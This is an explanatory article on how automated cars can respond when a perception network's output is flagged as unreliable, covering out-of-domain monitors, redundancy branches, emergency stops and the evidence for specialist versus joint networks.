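# Fallback measures for unreliable neural network perception: redundancy branches and emergency modes

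## What can a system do when a perception network's output becomes unreliable?

An automated car relies on perception networks, which are neural networks that turn data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings. One network draws boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, while another assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, kerb or person. The software that plans the car's path uses only these descriptions, not the images. A camera network trained on images from clear days may make mistakes in fog, which lowers contrast and blurs the edges of distant objects. The network still produces a complete description of every frame, in the usual format and at the usual rate, and a wrong description may contain no sign of the error.

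The drop in accuracy comes from how the network was trained. Engineers collect pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of a sensor reading and its correct label, and an optimiser adjusts the network until it assigns a high probability p(yᵢ | xᵢ) to the right labels. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that the trained network only approximates the unknown distribution behind the data, and that it relies on correlations between pixels and labels, with no concept of what a pedestrian is. Fog shifts the pixels into a region with little or no training data. The network still returns a value there, but few or no training examples constrained it. Engineers call an input in-domain if it resembles the training data and out-of-domain, or out-of-distribution, if it does not.

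The confidence score that most networks attach to their predictions is an obvious warning signal, but it can mislead. A classifier computes a raw score zₖ for each class k and converts these scores into confidence values with the softmax function, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The values sum to one even when the object belongs to none of the classes, which is one reason why Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, warn against reading a softmax value as the probability that the prediction is correct. The usual training loss also tends to make the values too high, even for inputs close to the training data.

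A network's confidence can increase as inputs move further from its training data. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero, so the whole network is a piecewise linear function. If an input moves far enough in one direction, the gap between the two highest raw scores usually grows in proportion to the distance. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring class a softmax value of 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives it more than 0.9999. Confidence is therefore not guaranteed to fall when accuracy does, although this doesn't imply near-certainty in fog, because pixel values have a fixed range and fog can move an image only a limited distance.

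Engineers can calibrate the confidence score by rescaling it until predictions with a confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. They can only do this on data they have, and Abrecht and colleagues note that calibration degrades outside the training distribution. In addition, when an object detector overlooks a pedestrian, it usually draws no box and so reports no score that could flag the error.

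The system therefore needs a monitor, a component that checks at run time whether a network's input or output is trustworthy and raises a flag if it is not. A monitor also makes mistakes, either by flagging a usable output (a false alarm) or by failing to flag a dangerously wrong one (a missed detection).

### The two measures and their origin

*Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (Sämann and Gross, 2023) names two possible measures for when a monitor flags a perception network's output as unreliable. The system can use redundancy branches, whose domain differs from the first network's because they use different training data or a different sensor. Or it can switch to an emergency mode that ends the application as soon as possible. The paper is about the monitor, which checks how well an added decoder can reconstruct the input image, and it covers the two measures in a single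 sentence.

In the fog case, the camera network is the primary branch, the perception path that the car uses in normal operation. A redundancy branch lets the car continue its trip. It could be another camera network trained on foggy images, or a network that uses radar data, since radar waves pass through fog with little loss. An emergency mode ends the trip by stopping the car or, in the case of a drone, by landing it.

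A redundancy branch is useful only if its domain differs from the main network's. A second computer running a copy of the same network would protect the car against a burnt-out chip, but in fog both copies would make the same mistakes on the same frames. Failure correlation measures this overlap as the Pearson correlation between the events "branch A is wrong" and "branch B is wrong". It is 1 for identical copies with the same input and 0 for branches that fail independently.

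An emergency mode needs less from perception, but a braking car still has to stay in its lane and avoid whatever is ahead. Whether the mode keeps the car safe also depends on the car's state when its perception is flagged as unreliable. A recovery set is a set of states in which the system can stay safe without the failed perception. A car at moderate speed on an empty road may well be in such a set, while one halfway through overtaking a lorry may not be.

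Neither measure was new in 2023. In January 2020, Willers and colleagues, who worked at Bosch and took part in the same project, had already listed what a system could do if a network reliably indicated that its prediction was untrustworthy: give more weight to parallel information paths, start an emergency manoeuvre, or hand over to the driver. They described these as established safety approaches, so the ideas come from general safety engineering and are now being applied to neural networks.

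Sämann's own contribution goes back to a framework that he published with two Volkswagen engineers. In it, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, sort the weaknesses of deep neural networks (DNNs) in highly automated driving (HAD) into five "insufficiencies":

- Lack of generalisation: accuracy falls when the input data differ in distribution from the training data. Fog is an example, and so is a network that learned from European cities and then drives in Asia, or a camera with a new lens or mounting angle.
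- Lack of robustness: disturbances in the input, such as dirt, raindrops or squashed insects on the lens, reduce performance. Stickers that an attacker designs to mislead the network also belong here.
- Lack of explainability: nobody can state rigorously which features of the input led to a prediction.
- Lack of plausibility: the network outputs physically impossible things, such as pedestrians of an impossible size, or gives wrong predictions a high confidence.
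- Lack of efficiency: the network needs too much computing time or memory for the hardware in the car.

An insufficiency in the network stays hidden until particular data trigger it. It then causes an error, a measurable malfunction of the network, which may lead to a failure of the whole vehicle, such as braking for no reason. The framework addresses insufficiencies with "safety mechanisms", ordered by stage of development from the choice of architecture through training and testing to monitoring in operation and later maintenance.

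Redundancy comes early in that order, as an architectural decision. Several networks with different data or sensors can perform the same task, so that others carry on if one malfunctions. Out-of-distribution detection comes much later, under monitoring, where Sämann and colleagues suggest reducing speed in response. The framework has no emergency mode and does not tie the flag to a switch between networks. The 2023 report adds both that link and the stop. Sämann and colleagues do already warn that hardware resources in a car are very limited, so inefficiency restricts how much redundancy a designer can include.

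### Failing safe and staying operational

Other branches of engineering have long dealt with the same choice. Railways use fail-safe design. When a train's brake line loses pressure, the brakes apply, the train stops, and the signals keep other trains away from it. An airliner at cruising altitude cannot stop, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational, which means they keep working after a fault, at least until the plane lands.

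Car engineers used these words inconsistently, as Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found when they compared the literature. Their own definitions start from the safe state, a state in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". For a combination of faults f they define the operability o(f):

- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function;
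- o(f) = 0 if it is in a safe state without providing its function;
- o(f) = −1 in every other case.

A system with o(f) = 0 is fail-safe for f if it has moved to a well-defined condition. A system with o(f) = 1 is fail-operational if it performs at least as well as a fault-free system should, and fail-degraded if it performs less well. A combustion engine in limp-home mode, for example, is fail-degraded.

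An emergency mode is meant to achieve o(f) = 0, and a redundancy branch o(f) = 1. Whether the branch makes the car fail-operational or only fail-degraded depends on how good the branch is. A radar that finds other vehicles but cannot read traffic signs might support only a slower or shorter trip. The labels also depend on where one draws the system boundary. Stolte and colleagues describe electronic steering with two motors. If one motor shuts down and goes limp, that motor is fail-safe, but the steering as a whole is fail-operational because the other motor is strong enough. A camera network can shut down within a perception system in the same way.

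Stolte and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for faults, but a camera network in fog has no fault, because every part works as designed. The car industry covers such cases in ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", and covers faults in electrical and electronic systems in a separate standard, ISO 26262. The taxonomy's definition of the safe state fits both kinds of case. Applying its other terms to out-of-domain inputs goes beyond what the taxonomy covers, although the logic of the choice is the same.

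The available safe states depend on who is driving. At Level 2 of the SAE scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5, the car steers and brakes while a person supervises it and serves as the fallback. If fog defeats the camera, the assistance function can warn the driver and switch itself off, because the driver is already watching the road and can take over, though people may not always do this well in practice. At Levels 4 and 5, no driver has that duty. If the software switched itself off, the car would keep moving at speed with nobody steering, which is a clear case of o(f) = −1.

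European law also rules out a handover on the move. Under the original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a fully automated vehicle with a driver's seat may switch between automated and manual driving only at a standstill. The automated system must therefore stop the car itself through a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which ends in a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition. Level 3 lies in between, with a user who must take over on request. If the user does not respond, China's new mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, requires the system to carry out such a manoeuvre on its own, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs.

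### What people specify and what the data fix

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speed, in which a system is designed to operate. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted global rules for automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Before that vote, the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarised a version of the UN Global Technical Regulation that requires manufacturers to describe the geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic for which they intend the system.

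A network's training domain is the distribution of its recorded data at the level of pixels or lidar points. No specification describes it in that detail because the possible combinations are practically infinite. The training domain can differ from the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions the car is designed to drive in. For example, if the ODD includes fog but the training images do not, the network may be wrong even though the car is driving in conditions it was designed for. If the ODD excludes fog, the car should end its trip once it recognises fog, however well the network performs.

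Abrecht and colleagues give a less visible case, the arrival of electric scooters. A city street in daylight remains inside the ODD, but many detection datasets contain no scooters, and a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. The planner would then predict walking pace for something that moves several times faster. The paper also describes an unfamiliar road sign that requires drivers to stop. The car may not stop if the network misses the sign. But if the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, the error causes no harm, and flagging the sign as unfamiliar would count as a false alarm even though it was new to the network.

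A car can also leave its operational design domain (ODD) while its perception network works as well as before. For example, it may cross the edge of its permitted area onto a street that looks like any other, and the trip should still end. A system therefore needs to check both the ODD and the network's input. A satellite position, a clock and a rain sensor can reveal a departure from the ODD, but they would not detect a replaced camera lens. A monitor that checks images might detect the new lens, but it would not detect that the car had crossed the boundary.

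The distinction also explains why switching sensors can help. Abrecht and colleagues treat each sensor's data as a separate distribution that depends on the same ODD. A stretch of foggy road can therefore be far outside the camera network's domain but well inside the radar network's.

### From the input to the vehicle's action

Each camera frame goes to the primary branch and the monitor. The primary branch outputs objects and free space, and the monitor may raise a flag. Both results go to the arbiter, which selects the branch output the vehicle acts on. The arbiter passes on the primary branch's output unless the monitor has raised a flag. If it has, the arbiter can select the redundancy branch, provided there is some evidence that the current input lies within that branch's domain. If no branch qualifies, the arbiter triggers the emergency mode. The planner computes a trajectory from the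 result, and the motion control turns the trajectory into steering and braking.

An arbiter can also act later in the processing chain and choose between finished trajectories. Stolte and colleagues describe one such design, Safe Halt, an emergency stop system from the German research project UNICAR*agil*. The normal driving software continually produces a trajectory for the trip and an emergency path with a maximum speed for each point. A separate perception system checks the corridor along the emergency path for obstacles, and Safe Halt uses the results to compute a speed profile that avoids collisions. A selector then forwards either the normal or the emergency trajectory, depending on the health of the subsystems. The selector has to be fail-operational because the vehicle can follow neither trajectory without it.

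Fog would test this design in two ways. A network without hardware faults looks healthy even when its output is unreliable, so the selector will never switch unless the health status includes the monitor's flag. The emergency path also comes from the normal driving software, which may already have been using wrong perception output when it planned the path. The separate perception system can make the car brake for an obstacle on that path, but it does not plan a new one.

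Each link also takes time, and at 100 km/h the car travels about 28 metres every second. A monitor that waits for several frames before raising a flag, to avoid false alarms, delays the arbiter's response while the car covers that distance. The lower speed that Sämann and colleagues proposed in 2020 helps because the car can slow down at the first sign of unreliable output, before the arbiter has selected a branch or a stop.

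## What does an out-of-domain flag tell the system, and how soon?

A redundancy branch or an emergency mode can help only after the monitor has raised an out-of-domain flag. The reconstruction monitor by Sämann and Gross takes ten seconds to raise a reliable one.

### A second decoder as the monitor

Sämann and Gross began with DeepLabV3+, a network for semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class. Its encoder compresses the image into a smaller set of numbers, called features, and its decoder turns the features into a map of classes. After training this network, they froze all its parameters and added a second decoder that learns to rebuild the original image from the same features. Freezing the parameters ensures that the second decoder cannot make the segmentation worse.

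An input image consists of 3 × 768 × 1280 numbers, and the encoder reduces it to 256 × 48 × 80, a third as many. The second decoder has to fill in what the compression removed, and it learns how to do so from the training images alone. The expectation was that it would rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. Its training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

Loss = 0.1 · KLD + 1 · MSE

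The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the pixels of the input and the reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KLD) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training on the KLD term cannot change a frozen encoder, so Sämann and Gross placed one more trainable layer in front of the second decoder.

In operation, the monitor converts the MSE into a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

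PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

A low PSNR suggests that the image is out-of-domain. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a PSNR of 20 dB corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 10% of the brightness range. At 13 dB, the typical error is about 22%.

Many monitors of this type reconstruct the image with a completely separate network. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) warns that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so the monitor may fail on different images than the perception network does. The shared encoder reduces this problem because the second decoder works from the same features as the segmentation.

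### Ten seconds of images

The experiment used Synthia, a set of computer-generated driving sequences that show the same roads in many seasons and kinds of weather. Sämann and Gross trained on 2,392 images of dawn from two sequences and tested on two others. The 1,775 dawn images in the test sequences counted as in-domain. The remaining 13,921 images showed conditions such as fog, rain, night, summer and winter, and counted as out-of-domain.

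Most in-domain images had a PSNR between 18 and 22 dB, and most out-of-domain images between 13 and 20 dB, so a single image between 18 and 20 dB could belong to either group. When Sämann and Gross averaged the PSNR over 50 successive images, the outliers evened out and the two groups no longer overlapped. Synthia has five images per second, so 50 images take 10 seconds. Before it even begins to brake, a car travels about 139 metres in that time at 50 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h.

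A higher frame rate would probably shorten the wait, as Sämann and Gross note. At 30 frames per second, 50 frames take 1.7 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 60 metres. But successive frames would then look almost the same, and a shadow that lowers the PSNR of one frame would also lower it in the next few. Averaging only helps to the extent that the frames differ, so the monitor might need more than 50 frames.

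A running average, updated with every frame, could also raise the flag sooner. Suppose dawn frames average 20 dB, foggy frames average 16 dB and the threshold is 18 dB. After the car enters the fog, the average over the last 50 frames falls to the threshold once 25 of them are foggy, which takes five seconds. The flag would take longer if the fog thickened slowly.

The perfect separation rests on little data. The 1,775 in-domain images fill only about 35 separate windows of 50. Even if these windows were independent, zero false alarms in 35 would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. An hour of driving has 360 such windows, so that rate would mean nearly 30 false alarms an hour. The windows also come from only two sequences, and Sämann and Gross observed the separation on the test images without trying a fixed threshold on new ones.

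All the images are synthetic, and the training domain is unusually narrow. A car manufacturer would train on images from day and night, summer and winter, and a decoder that can reconstruct all of those might also reconstruct fog fairly well. Sämann and Gross call their work a proof of concept, which seems right.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not reveal which outputs are wrong. Sämann and Gross measured segmentation accuracy with the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area where prediction and truth overlap by the total area that either covers, for each class, and averages the results. The out-of-domain images had a much lower mIoU as a group, but within each group the PSNR was almost useless as a guide to accuracy. Among individual in-domain images, the mIoU rose by only about 0.001 per decibel. Among out-of-domain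 images, it fell as the PSNR rose, so images that the decoder rebuilt better tended to have worse segmentations. Fog and darkness may remove detail, which would make an image easier to rebuild and harder to segment, but the experiment did not test this.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should look for wrong outputs in the first place. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs for which its output is correct:

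D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the true answer for the input x. The scope and the training domain overlap, but each contains inputs that the other does not. A monitor that flags everything outside the training domain therefore raises false alarms for unfamiliar inputs that the network handles correctly, and misses the errors that the network makes on familiar inputs.

To find out how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector. They knew which test images they had taken from elsewhere or altered, so they flagged exactly those. They tested two network architectures that classify small images, each on 27 test sets. Some sets contained objects of unknown classes, some contained blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and others contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors. With unknown classes, the perfect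 detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. With altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct predictions.

In their brightness experiment, one network classified 93.7% of the unaltered images correctly, and 80.4% after the researchers had doubled the brightness. With 10,000 images of each kind, the network would make 630 errors on the unaltered images and 1,960 on the bright ones. A perfect detector of bright images would catch the 1,960 errors but miss the other 630, about a quarter of the total, and it would also reject 8,040 correct predictions.

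*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a traffic sign detector for the European market that could make both kinds of error. The network may not have learned a rare sign because few training images show it. It may also have failed to learn a more common sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A monitor that compares images with the training data could flag the rare sign but is unlikely to flag the common one.

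### Errors that change the driving decision

A wrong output is not always dangerous, as when a network mistakes one stop sign for another. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, therefore want monitors to account for how an error affects the robot's decisions. In their example, a delivery drone is less likely to collide with something if it fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar species than if it fails to detect a nearby tree.

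The danger also depends on what the vehicle is doing. Ferreira and colleagues describe work by Dreossi and others on an obstacle detector for cars, whose errors were a threat only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. A monitor that receives only the image cannot tell these errors from harmless ones. It would also need the car's speed, the planned path and the positions of other road users, and some of these come from the perception that is in doubt. Sinha and colleagues suggest using other sensors too, but they regard the problem as largely unsolved for complex systems.

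### Where to set the threshold

Most monitors compute a score, and the developers choose the threshold for raising a flag. For Sämann and Gross's single images, a threshold of 18 dB would cause few false alarms but miss every out-of-domain image between 18 and 20 dB. Raising the threshold to 20 dB would catch nearly all of these but also flag the in-domain images in that range. Only a better score or more frames can reduce both false alarms and misses.

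Researchers often report how many invalid inputs a monitor detects when it accepts 95% of the valid ones. A monitor with this setting raises a false alarm on one usable frame in 20, which at five frames per second means one every four seconds on average. The developers could have the arbiter wait for three flagged frames in a row. If errors were independent, the monitor would flag three usable frames in a row only once in 8,000 cases. But a monitor that catches 90% of the bad frames would flag three in a row only 73% of the time, and the response would come two frames later. False alarms also tend to cluster because successive frames look alike, so the figure of one in 8,000 is too optimistic.

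A flag also reveals less when dangerous errors are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 frames have a dangerously wrong output, and that the monitor catches 90% of these and falsely flags 5% of the rest. It then raises 90 correct flags and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags indicate a dangerous error. A car that stopped at every flag would nearly always stop unnecessarily, and even a much lower rate of false flags would cause many unnecessary stops across a fleet.

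Developers usually have plenty of in-domain data, so they can measure the false alarm rate and set the threshold to control it. Conformal calibration, for example, does this with a statistical guarantee under certain assumptions. The missed-detection rate is harder to set because it depends on situations that nobody has recorded yet. Laboratory comparisons often avoid this difficulty. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, five of which needed a threshold, and for each of those five they used the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error. Finding these thresholds requires the correct answers for the test images, which a car on the road does not have.

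### Voting among several monitors

Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay (2024), in *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications*, propose combining three detectors by vote and compare two voting rules. Under "one out of three", a single detector is enough to raise the flag, while "two out of three" requires at least two to agree.

If each of three detectors has a false alarm rate a and a missed-detection rate m, and their errors are independent, raising the flag when at least one detector fires gives a false alarm rate of 1 − (1 − a)³ and a missed-detection rate of m³. Requiring at least two gives 3a² − 2a³ and 3m² − 2m³. The table shows the results for illustrative values of a = 2% and m = 10%.

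| Rule | False alarms | Missed detections |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 2% | 10% |
| One out of three | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Two out of three | 0.12% | 2.8% |

The first rule suits a system whose response causes little disruption, such as slowing down a little. The second improves on the single detector in both columns, so it is attractive if the response is a full stop.

These gains depend on the detectors failing independently. If all three miss the same frames, the missed-detection rate stays at 10% under either rule. Pitale and colleagues look for diversity by suggesting detectors that use different mathematics. One is a reject class, an extra output that the network learns to use for unfamiliar inputs. Another is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats points that it can separate in a few splits as outliers. A third is the local outlier factor, which compares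 how densely the data lie around a point and around its neighbours. The last two can still fail together because they can use the same hidden layer of the same network. If fog leaves that layer looking normal, both will probably miss it.

A vote's slowest member may also delay the result. Monte Carlo dropout, a common way to estimate uncertainty, runs the network repeatedly with some of its units switched off at random and measures how much the outputs vary. Pitale and colleagues say a dependable estimate needs tens or hundreds of runs. If one run takes 20 milliseconds, 50 successive runs take one second, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres.

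### How well monitors perform

Ferreira and colleagues reviewed dozens of detection methods and concluded that current research is not enough to firmly establish how well they work. Studies use different tests, and their results conflict. In an earlier benchmark, from 2021, Ferreira and other co-authors found that several methods performed unsatisfactorily despite good results in their original papers. They judged the detectors by the network's actual mistakes, and most of those that looked for unfamiliar inputs raised many false alarms and missed many errors.

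Guérin and colleagues tested a monitor called Outside-the-Box, which records the range of feature values in the training data and rejects inputs whose values fall outside it. On average over the 54 combinations of network and test set, it caught 75% of the classifier's errors, and 68% of its rejections were justified. When they left out the training images that the classifier had misclassified, it caught 77%. On the road, the share of justified rejections would probably be much lower than 68%, because the test sets contained far more unfamiliar and altered images than a normal drive would.

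At least one test of a whole vehicle gave better results. According to the survey by Ferreira and colleagues, Cofer and others combined four monitors for an aircraft that taxis using a neural network. In simulation, the monitoring system prevented every case in which the network would have steered the aircraft off the runway. Taxiing is slow and fairly simple, though, and an aircraft on the ground can brake to a halt. The survey also cites Haq and others, who found safety violations in driving simulations that were missed in tests on recorded data. A monitor may therefore protect a moving car less well than its score on a fixed set of images suggests.

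### What a flag leaves out

As Ferreira and colleagues observe, most studies of monitors end with a flag and leave open what the system should do next. A flag for the whole image does not identify the object that the network got wrong, and an average over the image may barely change when the network makes such an error. Suppose an unfamiliar object, which could be a pedestrian, covers 1% of a Synthia frame, or about 70 by 140 pixels, and the PSNR of the frame would otherwise be 20 dB. If the decoder rebuilds the object so badly that its pixels are off by half the brightness range, the PSNR falls only to 19.1 dB, a value at which the PSNRs of in-domain and out-of-domain images overlap.

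Some monitors give more detail. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) surveys systems in which a second network learns from examples of the first network's successes and failures. Some of these second networks predict a detector's accuracy over a sliding window of images. Others estimate whether a particular box contains a real object, or mark image patches where the perception system has probably overlooked an obstacle. A planner could use a marked patch to avoid one part of the road instead of treating the whole scene as unreliable. But the second network also has a training domain, so it may fail in the same conditions as the first, such as fog.

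A flag also does not show how long the problem will last. Glare may disappear after a second, while fog can last for the rest of the trip. Sinha and colleagues note that errors in shifted conditions persist from frame to frame, and they ask how many missed detections in a row a system can tolerate before it fails. At high speed, a single missed detection may be enough to cause a failure.

The cause of the flag also affects which fallback can help. If a camera has a fault or the light is bad, a backup sensor may restore the missing information. A clearer image will not help if the network has no class for the object, as with a dog when the network was trained only on the classes of a typical street dataset. Ferreira and colleagues therefore advise against relying on a better prediction for recovery in that case. A network with a suitable class, or a radar that detects an obstacle without classifying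 it, could still help, but the arbiter cannot tell from a bare flag whether the problem is poor input or a missing class.

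## Can a network trained on different data take over?

A redundancy branch can use the same camera and perform the same task as the primary branch, but with a network trained on different images. For example, a car could carry one segmentation network trained on daytime images and another trained on night images. Hodge and colleagues give the use of a day-trained network at night as an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but p(y | x), the probability of each label for a given input, does not. Because a pedestrian is still labelled a pedestrian after dark, the night network can use the same classes as the day network, and the planner can work with the output of either.

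A network trained on different data can help in some cases where a backup sensor can't. Ferreira and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that was trained in summer and then has to detect people in winter clothes. In their view, neither a backup sensor nor noise removal would solve this problem. A second network trained on images of people in coats and hoods might help. But if fog is so thick that a pedestrian leaves no trace in the camera image, no network can detect them from that image, whatever its training data.

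### Two networks, each with its own monitor

Sämann and Gross proposed branches with different training data but did not build any. Their monitor would extend to two networks without much change. The developers would train a day network and a night network and give each one its own reconstruction decoder. On the road, both networks process every frame, and each monitor compares its average score with its own threshold. The arbiter uses the branch whose monitor reports in-domain, which leads to four possible outcomes:

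| Day monitor | Night monitor | Typical scene | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Out-of-domain | Clear afternoon | Uses the day network |
| Out-of-domain | In-domain | Dark street | Uses the night network |
| In-domain | In-domain | Dusk | Keeps the network it is already using |
| Out-of-domain | Out-of-domain | Snowstorm | Uses another sensor or enters the emergency mode |

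At dusk, an arbiter that always selected the network with the better score might switch back and forth every few seconds, so it makes sense to keep the current network until its monitor flags a problem.

The two monitors' raw scores are also not comparable. Dark images contain little detail, so the night decoder may rebuild most of them well. Suppose the threshold is 18 dB for the day monitor and 24 dB for the night monitor. An image that scores 19 dB with the day decoder and 22 dB with the night decoder is in-domain only for the day network, but an arbiter that picked the higher score would choose the night network.

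The night branch rarely helps when the day monitor raises a false alarm. If the day monitor wrongly flags a sunny street, the night monitor will probably flag it too, this time correctly, because the night network was never trained on such images. The system then has to use another sensor or stop, as it would without the night branch.

### Running both networks or starting one on demand

If both networks run all the time, the arbiter can switch within one frame, but the car has to compute two outputs and uses only one. *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) reports the speed of several small segmentation networks on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer. Its version of PIDNet-L processed 92.6 images of 512 × 1024 pixels per second and used 132 MB of memory. Two such networks run one after the other would need about 22 milliseconds per frame, which fits into the 33 milliseconds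 between frames of a 30 Hz camera. With six cameras, they would need 130 milliseconds, about four times the time available.

The car could instead keep the night network in memory and run it only when needed, which saves computing time but not memory. If the car has to load the network first, the switch takes longer. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, assume that restarting a perception module takes half a second, which is an estimate rather than a measured value. A car at 130 km/h travels 18 metres in that time.

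The monitor causes a longer delay. The night monitor uses features from the night network's encoder, so it can't assess any image until that encoder is running. If the encoder starts only after the day monitor flags a problem, a monitor that averages over ten seconds needs another ten seconds to confirm that the night network is in-domain.

An on-demand branch therefore needs a signal that takes less computation to start it early. A clock and a light sensor would be enough for nightfall, and a map could show a tunnel ahead. Weather is harder to anticipate. *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision* (2025) uses a scenario classifier to adjust the perception settings and save energy. According to the paper, classifiers that judge difficulty by image quality may underestimate it in unseen scenarios. If such a classifier chose between networks, it could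 leave the car on the wrong one in the conditions for which the developers added the second.

The switch also affects the tracking of moving objects. A tracker links detections from successive frames, gives each object an identity and calculates its speed from the change in position. If the night network starts with an empty tracker, the tracker has to estimate every speed again. If two frames are 0.1 seconds apart and a cyclist's position is half a metre too far forward in one and half a metre too far back in the other, the estimated speed is wrong by 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. Over one second, the same errors would change the estimate by only 1 m/s. An empty tracker would also have no record of a pedestrian who had just walked behind a parked van.

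It is better to keep one tracker outside both networks and pass it the detections from whichever is in use. But the day network may have been wrong for several seconds before it was flagged as unreliable, so some existing tracks may be false. The tracker would have to treat recent tracks as uncertain until the night network confirms them, and it should not delete a track only because the night network has not detected the object yet. There seems to be little published evidence on how well such a handover works.

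### Why not train one network on everything?

A manufacturer that has enough night images to train a second network could add them to the first network's training set instead. The car would then need only one network and no way to switch. Supporters of separate networks can reply that a specialized network is more accurate in its own conditions, that developers can test it separately, or that a small onboard computer can't run a network large enough for all conditions.

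Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, tested the claim about accuracy with a dataset of driving images in fog, rain, snow and at night. For each of four network architectures, they trained one specialist per condition and one joint network on all the images. They then compared the joint network with the set of specialists on the complete test set, always using the specialist that matched the condition of the image. The figures are mIoU in per cent:

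| Architecture | Four specialists | One joint network |
|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 62.8 | 65.3 |
| DeepLabv2 | 54.9 | 55.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 69.6 | 70.0 |
| HRNet | 70.9 | 75.0 |

The joint network outperformed the specialists in every overall comparison, even though the specialists had the advantage of a perfect arbiter. Across 16 separate comparisons, each covering one architecture in one condition, a specialist did better only twice, by 0.1 and 0.9 percentage points. The joint networks learned from more images than any one specialist, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation, but a manufacturer that combined its data would have the same advantage.

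A real arbiter would also sometimes choose the wrong specialist, which can reduce performance substantially. The DeepLabv3+ fog specialist reached 68.7% in fog but only 40.7% at night, where the night specialist reached 59.2%. In snow, the night specialist reached 49.6%, compared with 70.5% for the snow specialist.

In the same experiment, a DeepLabv3+ trained without any night data reached 25.0% on the night images. It had trained only on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in normal conditions. The night specialist reached 59.2% and the joint network 60.9%. Some of the improvement may come from differences between the datasets other than darkness, but having suitable images clearly matters much more than putting them into a separate network.

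Adding difficult images to the training data does not have to reduce performance in good conditions. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained HRNet on both Cityscapes and their own dataset, it reached 81.2% on Cityscapes, compared with 80.4% after training on Cityscapes alone.

Leta and colleagues repeated the comparison with small real-time networks, and the joint versions still did better. In snow, four joint networks scored 72.1% to 73.8%, while the four snow specialists scored 63.3% to 68.0%. All of these networks had first trained on artificial fog, so the specialists had seen more than one condition, but the result does not support the idea that when computing is limited, small networks need to specialise because they have less capacity to learn several conditions at once.

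More images are not always enough, however. Leta and colleagues widened two small networks, BiSeNetV2 and DDRNet, and trained them on increasingly dense artificial fog, but in dense fog they reached only 56.9% and 57.8%. The original networks reached 74.2% and 74.1% with a small second encoder that had learned to extract features for rebuilding the clear image from the foggy one. The car does not need to run the rebuilding step, but the extra encoder still slows DDRNet from 350 to 205 frames per second. Two plain copies of DDRNet taking turns would run at about 175, so even here a better single network would be faster than a pair.

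Specialists do have some advantage in testing. Training the day network on night images changes the weights it also uses by day, and an average score can hide a loss in one class or one type of scene. DDRNet, for instance, lost 0.9 percentage points on clear images when Leta and colleagues added their encoder and fog training, although four other networks improved. Developers would have to repeat the daytime tests after every such change. If they add a separate night network, the day network and its test results stay the same, but they then have to test the monitors, the arbiter and the switch at dusk. Neither comparison measured which approach takes more work to test.

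The number of specialists can also grow quickly. The Synthia dataset that Sämann and Gross used treats rainy nights and winter nights as separate domains from rain, winter and night. An arbiter with only the four ACDC specialists would have to choose between the rain and night specialists on a rainy night, when the input may be outside both of their domains.

On this evidence, a manufacturer that knows about a condition and has data for it should normally start with one broad network. A second network makes more sense if the first has already passed its tests and the manufacturer wants to extend the car's use without changing that network.

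### Experiments with several networks at run time

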